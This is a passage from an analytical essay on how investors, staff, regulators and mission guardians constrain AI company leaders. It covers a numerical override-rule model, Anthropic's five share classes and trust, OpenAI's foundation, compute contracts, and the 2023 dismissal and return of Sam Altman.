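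Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita took up the argument in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020). The year before, the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, had declared that its members were committed to all their stakeholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita asked the signatories' companies who had approved the declaration. Only one of the 48 companies that replied said its board had, which suggests that few of them expected the declaration to change how they operated. The paper's main objection is that such declarations make leaders less accountable to shareholders without giving any other group the power to enforce those commitments.

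Stakeholder theorists have two good replies. Robert Phillips, Edward Freeman and Andrew Wicks pointed out in *What Stakeholder Theory Is Not* (2003) that managers have also enriched themselves in the name of shareholder value, so a single goal does not prevent abuse. The second is that the law can give stakeholders real power. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, German law reserves half the seats on the supervisory board for employees, although shareholders can choose the chair, who breaks ties. Employees on the board can obtain information and vote against the managers, so they do not depend on the managers' goodwill.

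The critics are right that adding duties without adding enforcement gives managers more excuses, including at public benefit corporations. But their critique is weaker when each group has its own way to put pressure on the company. If staff can leave and regulators can issue orders, a chief executive gains little by telling one group that her decision serves the other. Tirole's point about measurement is harder to answer, because outsiders need some way to tell whether leaders have served the public purpose or only claimed to.

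### A model with one issue

An invented example shows how much depends on the override rule, which sets how many groups, and which ones, must act together to reverse a decision. The speed of AI development is scored from 0, a complete halt, to 10, as fast as the company can go. Regulators want 2, staff want 5, investors want 9 and the leaders want 7. Each group prefers speeds closer to its own ideal, so staff dislike 3 and 7 equally. A speed survives unless the override rule lets one group, or several together, replace it with a speed they all prefer. The leaders choose the surviving speed closest to 7.

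Suppose first that all three groups must agree on a replacement. The leaders can then keep any speed from 2 to 9. They get 7 because going faster would make regulators and staff worse off, and going slower would make investors worse off. They could also have had 3 or 8 if they had wanted it.

The result changes if any two groups are enough to replace a speed. Regulators and staff would replace 7, or any other speed above 5, because both prefer 5. Staff and investors would replace any speed below 5. That leaves only 5, the median, which is the ideal of the group in the middle. The leaders have to accept it even though no single group can dictate to them.

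Acting together usually has drawbacks, such as legal fees or the risk of retaliation. Suppose each group loses 1 point by joining an override. Staff still join to replace a speed of 7 with 5, because they gain 2 points from the change. They don't join to replace 6 with 5, because the 1 point they would gain only offsets the loss. Speeds from 4 to 6 survive, and the leaders get 6. If each group loses 2 points by joining, the leaders get 7.

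In this example, the leaders need to make joining a pair less attractive only for staff. Regulators and investors want to move in opposite directions from any speed between 2 and 9, so neither can form a pair without staff. If staff lose 2 points by joining and the others lose nothing, the leaders still get 7.

If any one group alone can stop a speed more than 4 points from its ideal, regulators stop everything above 6 and investors stop everything below 5. Speeds from 5 to 6 survive, and the leaders get 6. If the groups tolerate only 3 points, regulators stop everything above 5 and investors stop everything below 6, so nothing survives. For any speed to survive, the groups must tolerate at least 3.5 points, half the distance between the regulators' ideal and the investors'.

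| Rule for overturning the leaders | Speeds that survive | What the leaders get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three groups must agree | 2 to 9 | 7 |
| Any two groups suffice | 5 | 5 |
| Any two suffice, and joining costs each 1 point | 4 to 6 | 6 |
| Any two suffice, and joining costs each 2 points | 3 to 7 | 7 |
| Any one can stop a speed more than 5 points from its ideal | 4 to 7 | 7 |
| Any one can stop a speed more than 4 points from its ideal | 5 to 6 | 6 |
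| Any one can stop a speed more than 3 points from its ideal | None | Depends on the default |

When no option is acceptable to all the groups, who benefits depends on what happens until they agree. If development halts in the meantime, the result is 0, which is 2 points from what regulators want and 9 points from what investors want. If the leaders may carry on, the deadlock gives them complete freedom.

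The three groups have equal rights in every row of the table, and their wishes never change. Yet the leaders get anything from exactly what they want to what staff want, or find that no speed is acceptable. Balance alone therefore does not make leaders autonomous, and sharper disagreement does not necessarily help them. If regulators wanted 0 and investors wanted 10, leaders could choose any speed on the scale when all three groups must agree to overturn it, but still only 5 when any two groups can.

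Leaders can also gain freedom by knowing more than the other groups. Suppose that any two groups can override the leaders, that each loses 1 point by doing so, and that only the leaders know the true speed. The leaders go at 7 and persuade staff that the speed is 6. Staff then think they have too little to gain from an override, so the leaders get the speed they want. Hiding one point of speed helps them as much as raising each group's loss from an override from 1 point to 2.

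### More than one issue

When any two groups can force a change, the median position is stable because the groups disagree about only one issue. Companies also have to decide how much access to give the government, what to publish and how to spend money. With two or more issues, there is usually no stable choice.

A map with two issues as its axes and each group's ideal policy marked as a point shows why. Each group wants the company's policy to be as close to its own point as possible. Any two groups can therefore both gain by moving the policy towards the line segment between their points, unless the policy is already on that segment. Three groups make three pairs, so a stable policy would have to lie on all three sides of a triangle at once, and no point does. The exception is when the three points lie on one straight line, which is equivalent to having a single issue.

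The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved a stronger result in *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting Models and Some Implications for Agenda Control* (1976). When voters judge policies by distance in this way and no stable policy exists, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. A majority prefers each new policy to the one before it, yet the series can end at a policy that everyone likes less than the starting point. Whoever chooses the proposals and their order can therefore steer the result.

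To see how, suppose the groups also care about how much access the government has to the company's models, on a scale from 0 to 10. Regulators and investors want 8, staff want 1 and the leaders want 6. Everyone's preferred speed stays the same. The table shows how far three possible packages of speed and access are from each group's ideal.

| Package | Speed | Government access | Distance for regulators | Distance for staff | Distance for investors |
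| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 8 | 2.0 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 5.4 | 2.2 | 7.1 |
| C | 8 | 6 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

Regulators and investors prefer A to B, regulators and staff prefer B to C, and staff and investors prefer C to A. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each group has a clear ranking.

The leaders like C best. They can ask the groups to choose first between A and B, which A wins, and then between A and C, which C wins. Groups that look ahead could defeat this plan. Regulators would see that voting for A leads to C, and would back B in the first round because B can beat C in the second. But leaders who expect this can reverse the order, putting B against C first and the winner against A. Because B would lose to A in the second round, a first-round vote for B is in effect a vote for A. Staff and investors prefer C to A, so they vote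 for C, and it wins both rounds.

AI companies don't hold ballots like this among investors, staff and regulators, but their leaders decide which combinations to offer and when, and can talk to each group separately. Anthropic's chief executive, for example, can propose changes to its safety policy. Leaders with this power can break up a coalition by offering one of its members a better deal on another issue.

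The same instability threatens leaders who cannot control which proposals are considered. With two issues, no compromise is stable, because some pair of groups would prefer another package to whichever one the leaders choose. An outside body that can put its own proposal to the groups or to the board would therefore remove much of the leaders' advantage.

### Testing the argument

A balance among the groups can free leaders only on decisions about which the groups disagree. Investors and staff who disagree about speed may both oppose an accounting fraud. If all three groups wanted a speed of 5, leaders could choose no other speed, even if blocking a choice required all three groups to object.

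The groups also disagree internally. Some investors want to sell within a year, while others plan to hold their shares for a decade. Staff include both safety researchers and salespeople, and a defence ministry may want an AI model that a legislature is trying to delay. Such divisions make it harder for a group to act, so leaders may have more freedom than if each group were united, but they may also have less, because an attorney general can sue without the agreement of other public bodies.

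The second step, that no single group can dictate, is true of most AI companies, but it doesn't establish much. If enough groups each rule something out, leaders have few options left even if nobody tells them what to do.

Each company's rules determine whether the groups have to act together. The OpenAI Foundation's power over the company's board doesn't depend on a coalition of investors, staff and regulators, and neither does Musk's voting control of SpaceX. The foundation is a mission guardian and belongs to none of the three groups, so its directors could restrain OpenAI's leaders even if the groups were deadlocked, or protect those leaders from all three.

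The weakest step is the claim that groups cannot act unless they agree on an alternative. They may be able to remove a leader without one. Suppose the leaders have chosen a speed of 7, and each group expects a successor to choose a speed it prefers. Regulators expect 3, staff expect 5 and investors expect 9. All three would vote for removal, although at least two of them must be wrong about the successor. Marx predicted the same kind of alliance, united only by opposition, when he wrote that the classes would turn against Bonaparte.

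Groups can also compensate one another for agreeing. Without compensation, the rule that all three must agree gives the leaders their full 7. If the speed moved to 5, regulators and staff would each gain 2 points and investors would lose 2. If regulators and staff can pass on more than 2 of their 4 points, investors will agree to the move. With free bargaining, 5 is the only speed the groups would not agree to change, because it has the smallest total distance from their three ideals. But the combined gain from moving to 5 is only 2 points, so if the move also left each of the three groups 1 point worse off, the leaders would again be protected.

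Such deals are difficult in practice. A regulator generally cannot pay shareholders to accept a delay, though a government may be able to offer contracts, subsidies or protection from lawsuits. Staff can accept lower pay or promise to stay. Each group must also trust the others to keep to the deal, and the leaders may be the only people in regular contact with all three.

Leaders whom investors, staff and regulators cannot overrule may still lack a real choice, because competition from rival developers can push them towards a course that none of those groups demanded. Leaders may also disagree with one another, so a balance that protects Anthropic's founders as a group does not necessarily protect any one of them.

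A more basic objection is that investors, staff and regulators overlap. Employees often own shares, governments buy from the companies they regulate, and some investors are also suppliers or rivals. If two of the groups share the same interest, there may be only two competing sides instead of three.

This kind of overlap can work for or against the leaders. Suppose that share ownership moves the speed staff want from 5 to 8. If any two groups can override the leaders without penalty, 8 is now the only speed that survives, so staff and investors force the leaders to go faster than they would like. If joining an override carries a penalty of 1 point, speeds from 7 to 9 survive and the leaders get the 7 they want, partly because the change in what staff want has brought a majority closer to the leaders' view.

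A government that depends on a company's products may likewise object less to its speed. If that moves the regulators' ideal from 2 to 6, and any group can stop a speed more than 4 points from its own ideal, then no group can stop speeds from 5 to 9, and the leaders raise their speed from 6 to 7. But a government customer can also put pressure on the company by cancelling a contract, which doesn't require a new law. Employees with shares have more reason to follow the company's finances, and more to lose if they force out its leaders. Leaders can create some of this overlap by paying staff in shares and selling to the state, so they have some influence over the balance that constrains them.

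## What investors can and cannot make leaders do

Companies can issue shares that carry many votes or none, and founders use them to raise money without giving up control.

### High-vote shares at SpaceX and Meta

Companies that keep their founders in control usually give them shares with ten votes each and sell the public shares with one. Suppose a company has 100 shares and its founder holds 10, all with ten votes. The founder has 100 votes and everyone else has 90, so a tenth of the shares carries about 53% of the votes. With ten-vote shares, a founder needs just over one-eleventh of the company's shares, or about 9.1%, for a majority.

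Selling new shares weakens this kind of control. If the company in the example sells 11 more one-vote shares, the founder has 100 votes out of 201 and loses the majority. Founders can avoid this by selling shares without votes, as Google's parent Alphabet does with its class C stock, or by starting with a wide margin. Musk has 85% of the votes at SpaceX. To cut that to half, the company would have to sell new one-vote shares equal to 70% of all existing votes. Zuckerberg has a narrower margin at Meta, where about an eighth of the shares gives him around 60% of the votes.

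Other shareholders can still put proposals to the annual meeting, but the founder can vote them down. Activist shareholders at Meta spent years using such proposals to press the company on children's safety, and it resisted them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Nobody knows whether the proposals would have prevented that payment, but the activists could not make Zuckerberg try them.

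Investors buy such shares anyway. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that 41% of the companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. He cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have listed since 1980. Over their first three years, those with more than one class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not be the cause, since founders of the most promising companies are best placed to insist on it, but the figures help explain why investors rarely refuse.

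### Anthropic's five classes of stock

With ten-vote shares, founders' votes still depend on how many shares they own. Anthropic's founders ended that dependence when the company went public in November 2026. Its stock now comes in five classes, which Lichtenberg and NDTV Profit describe as follows.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public and the founders | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
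| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven founders (one share) | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | Yes | None, unless the law requires a vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Limited matters only |

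Shareholders decide most matters by the general vote, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders' single class F share always carries 50.1% of that vote. If class A holders cast 1,000 votes, the founders' share counts for 1,004, and if Anthropic doubles the number of class A shares, it counts for 2,008. Anthropic can therefore sell any amount of stock without endangering the founders' majority.

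The founders also own class A shares, which they vote individually. After the listing, each had about 3.2% of that class, or 1.6% of the general vote, according to Financial Express. Together with the class F share, this gives the seven founders about 61% of the general vote, but they hold only about a tenth of the company's value. Lichtenberg puts the 846.8 million shares held by Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund at about 5% of the company, so each founder's roughly 240 million shares are worth about 1.4% of it.

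Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of that equity. If they all do, they will together own about 2% of Anthropic and still cast more than half of the general vote. The gifts would also affect the conflict of interest that Jensen and Meckling described, because a decision that lowers the company's value by $1 billion costs a founder about $14 million today but would cost less than $3 million afterward. Founders would then find it easier to put safety ahead of profit, but they would also lose less money if they misjudged.

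Founder LLC decides by majority, so any four of the seven founders can direct the class F share with or without Amodei, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member. A founder who is outvoted in the LLC can vote his or her own class A shares the other way, but this cannot change the result because the class F share's 50.1% is already a majority.

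If the founders fail to reach a majority, for example because one of the seven has left and the rest split three against three, Founder LLC must divide the class F vote in the same proportions as the class A vote. The public's votes then decide the matter, although the founders still hold about 22% of class A. Ordinary shareholders have few other ways to gain a real say.

As founders leave the LLC, those who remain gain power until the class F share lapses, which happens only after the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. With three members left, two would be enough to direct 50.1% of the general vote.

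Even after the class F share lapses, investors will not be able to take over the board quickly. Directors will then serve three-year terms, with only one of three groups up for election each year, KSL reports. The trust will keep choosing most of the directors because its class T share has no expiry date. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its structure could make an unwanted merger or takeover offer more difficult, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

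### The trust and who can overrule it

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions, although it mainly has to work through the directors it elects. The charter in force before the listing also required Anthropic to notify the trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. loops presumes that this was meant to give the trust time to act through its directors.

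The trust has five seats. In November its four trustees were Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO*, drawing on the final prospectus, that the trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. They must give notice to the board's nominating and governance committee, which is weaker than a veto but means that Daniela Amodei, a founder who sits on the committee, learns of a new trustee before the appointment.

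The trust's majority of four board seats out of seven is also less secure than it looks. Zinner notes that one of the four requires an additional approval. If the trust's other three directors disagree with the three whom shareholders elect, that director has the deciding vote, so whoever can withhold the approval has some influence over close decisions. An empty seat also weakens the trust, as happened after one of its directors resigned in May 2026.

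The original design of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust let shareholders overrule the trustees, so that a handful of trustees would not have unchecked power over the company's leaders. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a large enough majority of shareholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would grow over time. Critics saw this as a serious weakness, and the 2024 forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the public did not know how many shareholders it would take. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of investors could still terminate the trust.

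Those accounts all predate the new share classes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the October registration statement that the founders can overrule the trust if employees support them. If that is right, the listing has moved the power to override the trust from shareholders in general to people who work at the company.

Arithmetic supports at least part of this conclusion. If the founders vote both their own shares and the class F share, all other shareholders together have about 39% of the general vote, which is too little for a supermajority at any threshold. The result could differ under a rule that counted each class separately or counted money invested. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic filed the trust agreement, which governs amendments, as an exhibit to the registration statement.

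The evidence suggests that outside investors can no longer remove the trust on their own, but the founders and employees together probably can. This makes the trust a check on one founder, or on a divided group of founders, more than on united founders with staff support. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to take over after that.

Anthropic employees' class E shares carry a vote on special matters. Mowshowitz reports that employees hold them almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity, and that the shares expire when the class F share does. According to Rijo, employees who join a competitor lose their class E shares, so those who leave for a rival because they object to Anthropic's course lose this vote.

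### OpenAI's foundation

The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI because it alone appoints the company's directors. The reorganisation of October 2025 left the foundation with about 26% of the company and Microsoft with about 27%, while employees and other investors held the rest. Shareholders other than the foundation therefore own almost three-quarters of OpenAI but cannot choose any of its directors.

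The stake still influences the foundation's incentives. It was worth about $130 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $500 billion at the time, and each $1 billion fall in that valuation would leave the foundation with $260 million less to spend on charity. Anthropic designed its trust to avoid this incentive, and its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements to keep the trustees from having a financial interest in the company. OpenAI's foundation therefore has more reason than Anthropic's trustees to avoid an expensive safety decision.

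OpenAI's foundation is an even weaker check on the leadership because its board overlaps with the company's. Directors who sit on both and approve a release for the company would have to reverse their own decision to stop it through the foundation. Anthropic's trustees are separate from its board, so they would not have to reverse a decision they had made themselves.

Public investors have not yet decided how much they will pay for OpenAI shares that give them no control. Fortune quotes a prediction that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement protecting the foundation's power if the company's structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. Investors may therefore give a company's leaders a reason to weaken the body that guards its mission, even if they cannot vote to remove that body.

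### Can a mission guardian do too much?

One view is that guardians eventually fail to stop a company from putting profit first. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called this tendency "amoral drift" in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). Suppose a company forgoes a profitable but polluting line of business, and its shares trade at $100. A bidder who could raise their value to $110 by restarting the line offers $105. A small shareholder who dislikes pollution may still sell, because her few shares will not decide the outcome and she gains $5 on each. If enough shareholders reason this way, the bidder wins and the pollution resumes.

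The controlling rights at OpenAI and Anthropic prevent a bidder from taking over either company. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an unsigned 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that drift can happen even without a takeover. Frontier AI developers depend on a few large investors and on employees who own stock. These investors and employees can threaten to withdraw resources or labor the company needs, as happened when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023.

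Fried and Reiter, in a paper that Fortune covered in June 2026, warn that a mission guardian may do too little, or may do too much and impose large losses on investors who have no way to correct it. Their evidence includes Ben & Jerry's, the American ice-cream maker. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to let an independent board protect the brand's social mission, while Unilever ran the business side and appointed the chief executive. The independent directors chose most of their own successors.

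In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Several American states responded by selling Unilever securities or barring their pension funds from buying them, so a decision about one of Unilever's hundreds of brands hurt Unilever's shareholders. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to its local licensee, which continued the sales. Ben & Jerry's independent board sued to stop the deal and later settled. The board could start an expensive fight, but Unilever was able to get round the decision because it controlled the business.

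For this reason Ben & Jerry's is evidence for both theories. Its board did more than the owner wanted, and the owner then prevailed. The case is a limited guide to AI companies, because ice cream was a small part of Unilever and a mistaken boycott was easy to reverse. Investors bear most of the loss if a trust wrongly blocks a model, but much of the harm from wrongly allowing a dangerous one falls on people who own no shares. Someone who cares mainly about investors will therefore want a way to overrule a trust that intervenes too much, while someone who cares about the public will worry more about a trust that intervenes too little.

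According to Fortune, the paper prefers Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because a supermajority of investors could end the trust. That argument is much weaker if the listing gave that power to founders and employees. Anthropic's investors would then have no remedy of their own if the trust overreached, and the public would have none if the founders overruled a trust that was doing its job.

OpenAI in 2023 is still the clearest case of an AI guardian using its power against a chief executive. The attempt failed within five days, which supports the drift theory, at least where staff and investors agree. The abrupt dismissal also illustrates what Fried and Reiter fear. A guardian that seldom acts has little chance to build support first, so its actions may be more disruptive and easier to reverse.

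### What investors obtain without votes

Investors have the most power just before they hand over their money. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that let investors ask for it back if the company did not change its structure within two years. The following spring SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to invest up to $40 billion but could reduce this to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete a reorganisation by the end of 2025. OpenAI completed one that October, although none of these investors had a vote that could force it to.

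The investors did not get everything they might have wanted. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that the for-profit company would take control of its operations and business, but it dropped that plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The investors' conditions help explain why OpenAI reorganised when it did, but they did not settle who would control the reorganised company. Because Altman also wanted the reorganisation, the episode is better evidence of what investors can speed up than of what they can impose on unwilling leaders.

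Meta in 2022 is a better test of whether investors can make a founder act against his wishes. Zuckerberg controlled the shareholder vote, and advertising gave the company plenty of cash. But its share price had fallen by more than half since the start of the year, partly because investors disliked his spending on virtual reality. On 24 October the investor Brad Gerstner published a letter asking Meta to cut staff costs by at least 20% and capital spending by at least $5 billion a year, and to limit its investment in virtual reality to $5 billion a year. The shares lost about a quarter of their value in one day that week. On 9 November Zuckerberg laid off 11,000 people, about 13% of the workforce.

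Zuckerberg did not give way on virtual reality, the project he cared about most. The division responsible lost $13.7 billion in 2022 and $16.1 billion in 2023. It is harder to tell whether the letter led him to cut costs, since advertising revenue was falling and he may have decided on the layoffs without it. A low share price can hurt even a founder whom nobody can dismiss, because it reduces his wealth and the value of the stock the company pays its staff with.

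Investors can put little pressure on Anthropic's leaders in the near future by refusing to provide new money. The company had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales in November, according to Zinner. Shareholders who regret buying can sell their shares, which may lower the price, but they cannot take their money back from the company. By investing so much at once, they gave up much of their power to set conditions later.

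### Compute contracts and suppliers that own shares

Most of that money goes to compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Anthropic has about $900 billion in contractual commitments spread over many years, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. The June cash and the proceeds of the share sales would cover about three and a half years of payments at that rate. They come to little more than a quarter of the total commitments, so the rest must come from customers, lenders or new investors.

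Anthropic's sales are growing quickly but do not yet leave it much money to spare. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that pace. That is slightly less than the commitments due over the following year, and the company also has salaries and other bills to pay. Mowshowitz reports that its bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, so lenders see some risk.

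Most of Anthropic's cloud contracts cannot be cancelled. The company must spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Mowshowitz quotes. If Anthropic held back new models for six months, about $35 billion would fall due at the current rate. It could keep selling its existing models and use spare capacity for research, so it would not lose that whole sum. But a long delay would risk the growth it needs to pay later bills.

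Some of the companies Anthropic must pay are also its shareholders. After the listing and a private sale alongside it, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, Zinner reports. The buyers in the $26 billion private sale were Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and the investment arm of the chipmaker TSMC. All seven received class N shares, which carry no general votes. Five of them already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners.

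Broadcom leases computing equipment to Anthropic, has agreed to lend it up to $42 billion towards the rent, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic stock in November. Anthropic never receives the loan in cash. Rijo explains that when rent is due, Anthropic can issue Broadcom a note instead of paying. Interest on the notes is 9% a year, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. The rate is 13% for notes issued during what the agreement calls a breach period. On $1 billion of rent, a year's interest comes to about $93 million at the lower rate and $136 million at the higher one.

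Google's financing gives Anthropic's leaders a more direct incentive to sell more, whatever they think about safety. The agreement allowed Google to tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and the public version of the contract leaves those targets out. But the listing reduced this pressure. Google paid about $10 billion for shares in November, and the amount still available under the agreement fell from $20 billion to $10 billion. Anthropic received that cash without having to meet the conditions that would otherwise have applied.

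Suppliers could try to use their position to influence Anthropic's decisions about its models, though Zinner cautions that contractual rights do not show that any supplier has done so. Cutting Anthropic off would be expensive for Amazon and Google. They would lose a customer that owes each of them more than $100 billion, and their shares in Anthropic would fall in value. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a *Fortune* report that roughly half of both companies' recent AI profit gains came from revaluing those shares.

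Google's interests conflict as well. It might gain as a rival developer if Anthropic slowed down, but it gains as a supplier and shareholder when Anthropic grows. Anthropic's use of several suppliers gives it some protection, although a company that has adapted its software to one kind of chip cannot quickly move all its work to another. A complete cut-off is therefore less plausible than smaller forms of pressure, such as bargaining harder over the next contract or giving another customer priority when chips are scarce.

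Contracts probably bind Anthropic's leaders more than shareholders' votes do. Outside shareholders cannot outvote united founders on anything in the general vote, but the founders cannot vote away the consequences of a missed payment. Contracts do not determine which model the leaders release, however. Fixed payments and revenue targets make delay expensive but do little to discourage leaders who want to move quickly. Founders who expect to slow down for safety would need to keep these commitments small beforehand. Anthropic's leaders instead ordered years of capacity in advance.

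## What staff can and cannot make leaders do

The computing capacity that AI companies have ordered is of little use without people who know how to train models on it. They have no votes on the board, but they can leave or object. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a study of how people react when an organisation they depend on gets worse.

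Leaving and complaining affect each other. A manager has more reason to listen to a complaint from someone who could start work at a rival next week. But when leaving is easy, internal criticism can also weaken, because the people who mind most about a decline tend to go first. Hirschman thought loyalty was useful partly because it keeps critics inside long enough to argue. If the most worried researchers at an AI company resign in protest, its leaders may face less opposition afterwards.

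### Why departures are expensive

It takes years to train people who can improve on the best existing models. In *Researchers United*, a Brookings essay, a venture capitalist who invests in AI reports being told by an AI technologist that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number had grown by early 2025, when the essay appeared, but the leading researchers were still earning $5 million a year or more.

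Staff who train large models can do far more damage to a company by leaving together than by leaving one at a time, because much of what they know is not written down. They learn from failed training runs which settings make a model unstable and which early signs of trouble they can ignore. Suppose four engineers at a company know how to rescue a run that goes wrong. If one leaves, the other three can still do it and can teach a newcomer, but if all four leave in the same week, nobody is left to do either.

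This gives staff a reason to act together, but whoever moves first takes a risk. An engineer who resigns alone gives up her unvested shares and changes little. She would leave if enough colleagues did too, but they are waiting to know that she will. An employer that offers to hire the whole group removes this problem.

The law also affects how easily staff can leave for a rival. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar former employees from working for a competitor. British law allows such agreements if they are reasonable. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used them to keep some researchers in Britain out of the industry for up to a year.

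The power that staff get from being scarce has limits. The Brookings essay concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, that leaders control training budgets, and that others will replace those who resign over a company's direction. AI systems that do research could also make staff less scarce.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Altman ran the company with Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chairman, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, worked elsewhere and owned no shares in OpenAI. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said Altman was dismissed because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but it gave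 no examples.

Brockman resigned the same day. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that, by Brockman's account, she was the only manager who had known in advance. At a hastily arranged staff meeting, at least two employees asked Sutskever whether the dismissal was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover" (Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues, The Information). McCauley later testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup" (Piedmont Exedra).

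Sources told reporters on Saturday that the board wanted Altman back because investors and employees were pressing for it. Sutskever has testified that the directors also talked that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. He opposed it, and the talks soon ended because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch.

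On Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI laboratory. OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. By the end of the day, 747 of the company's 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Fan and Nguyen report nearly 670 out of 700, probably from earlier in the day. The signatories included Murati, several other executives and Sutskever himself.

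The threat was credible because the signatories could work elsewhere. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reported that Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, was also courting OpenAI's staff.

Many of them also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* reported that the dismissal put the sale in doubt. The buyers planned to spend up to $1 billion and perhaps more. Divided equally among 770 employees, $1 billion would have come to about $1.3 million each, although some sellers were outside investors and employees' holdings varied widely.

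Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* reported that the share sale was back on. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, whom the staff had named in their letter as a suitable director, became chairman, and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers also joined. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board.

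### What the review and the lawsuit revealed

The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate, and published a summary of its findings in March 2024. The lawyers found that the old board's statement accurately described its reasons. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. They also found that the directors had acted hastily, without making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. According to the summary, the firm concluded that the board had the discretion to dismiss him but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman then rejoined the board. The directors who commissioned the review had taken office as part of the deal that brought him back to OpenAI, and they did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot check the summary against the evidence.

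More evidence came from Sutskever's October 2025 deposition in a lawsuit in which Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's non-profit mission. Sutskever said he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman. He wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to the outside directors because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear if he knew about them. Many of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever did not check her account with the other people involved, and he came to regard first-hand knowledge as critical in such matters.

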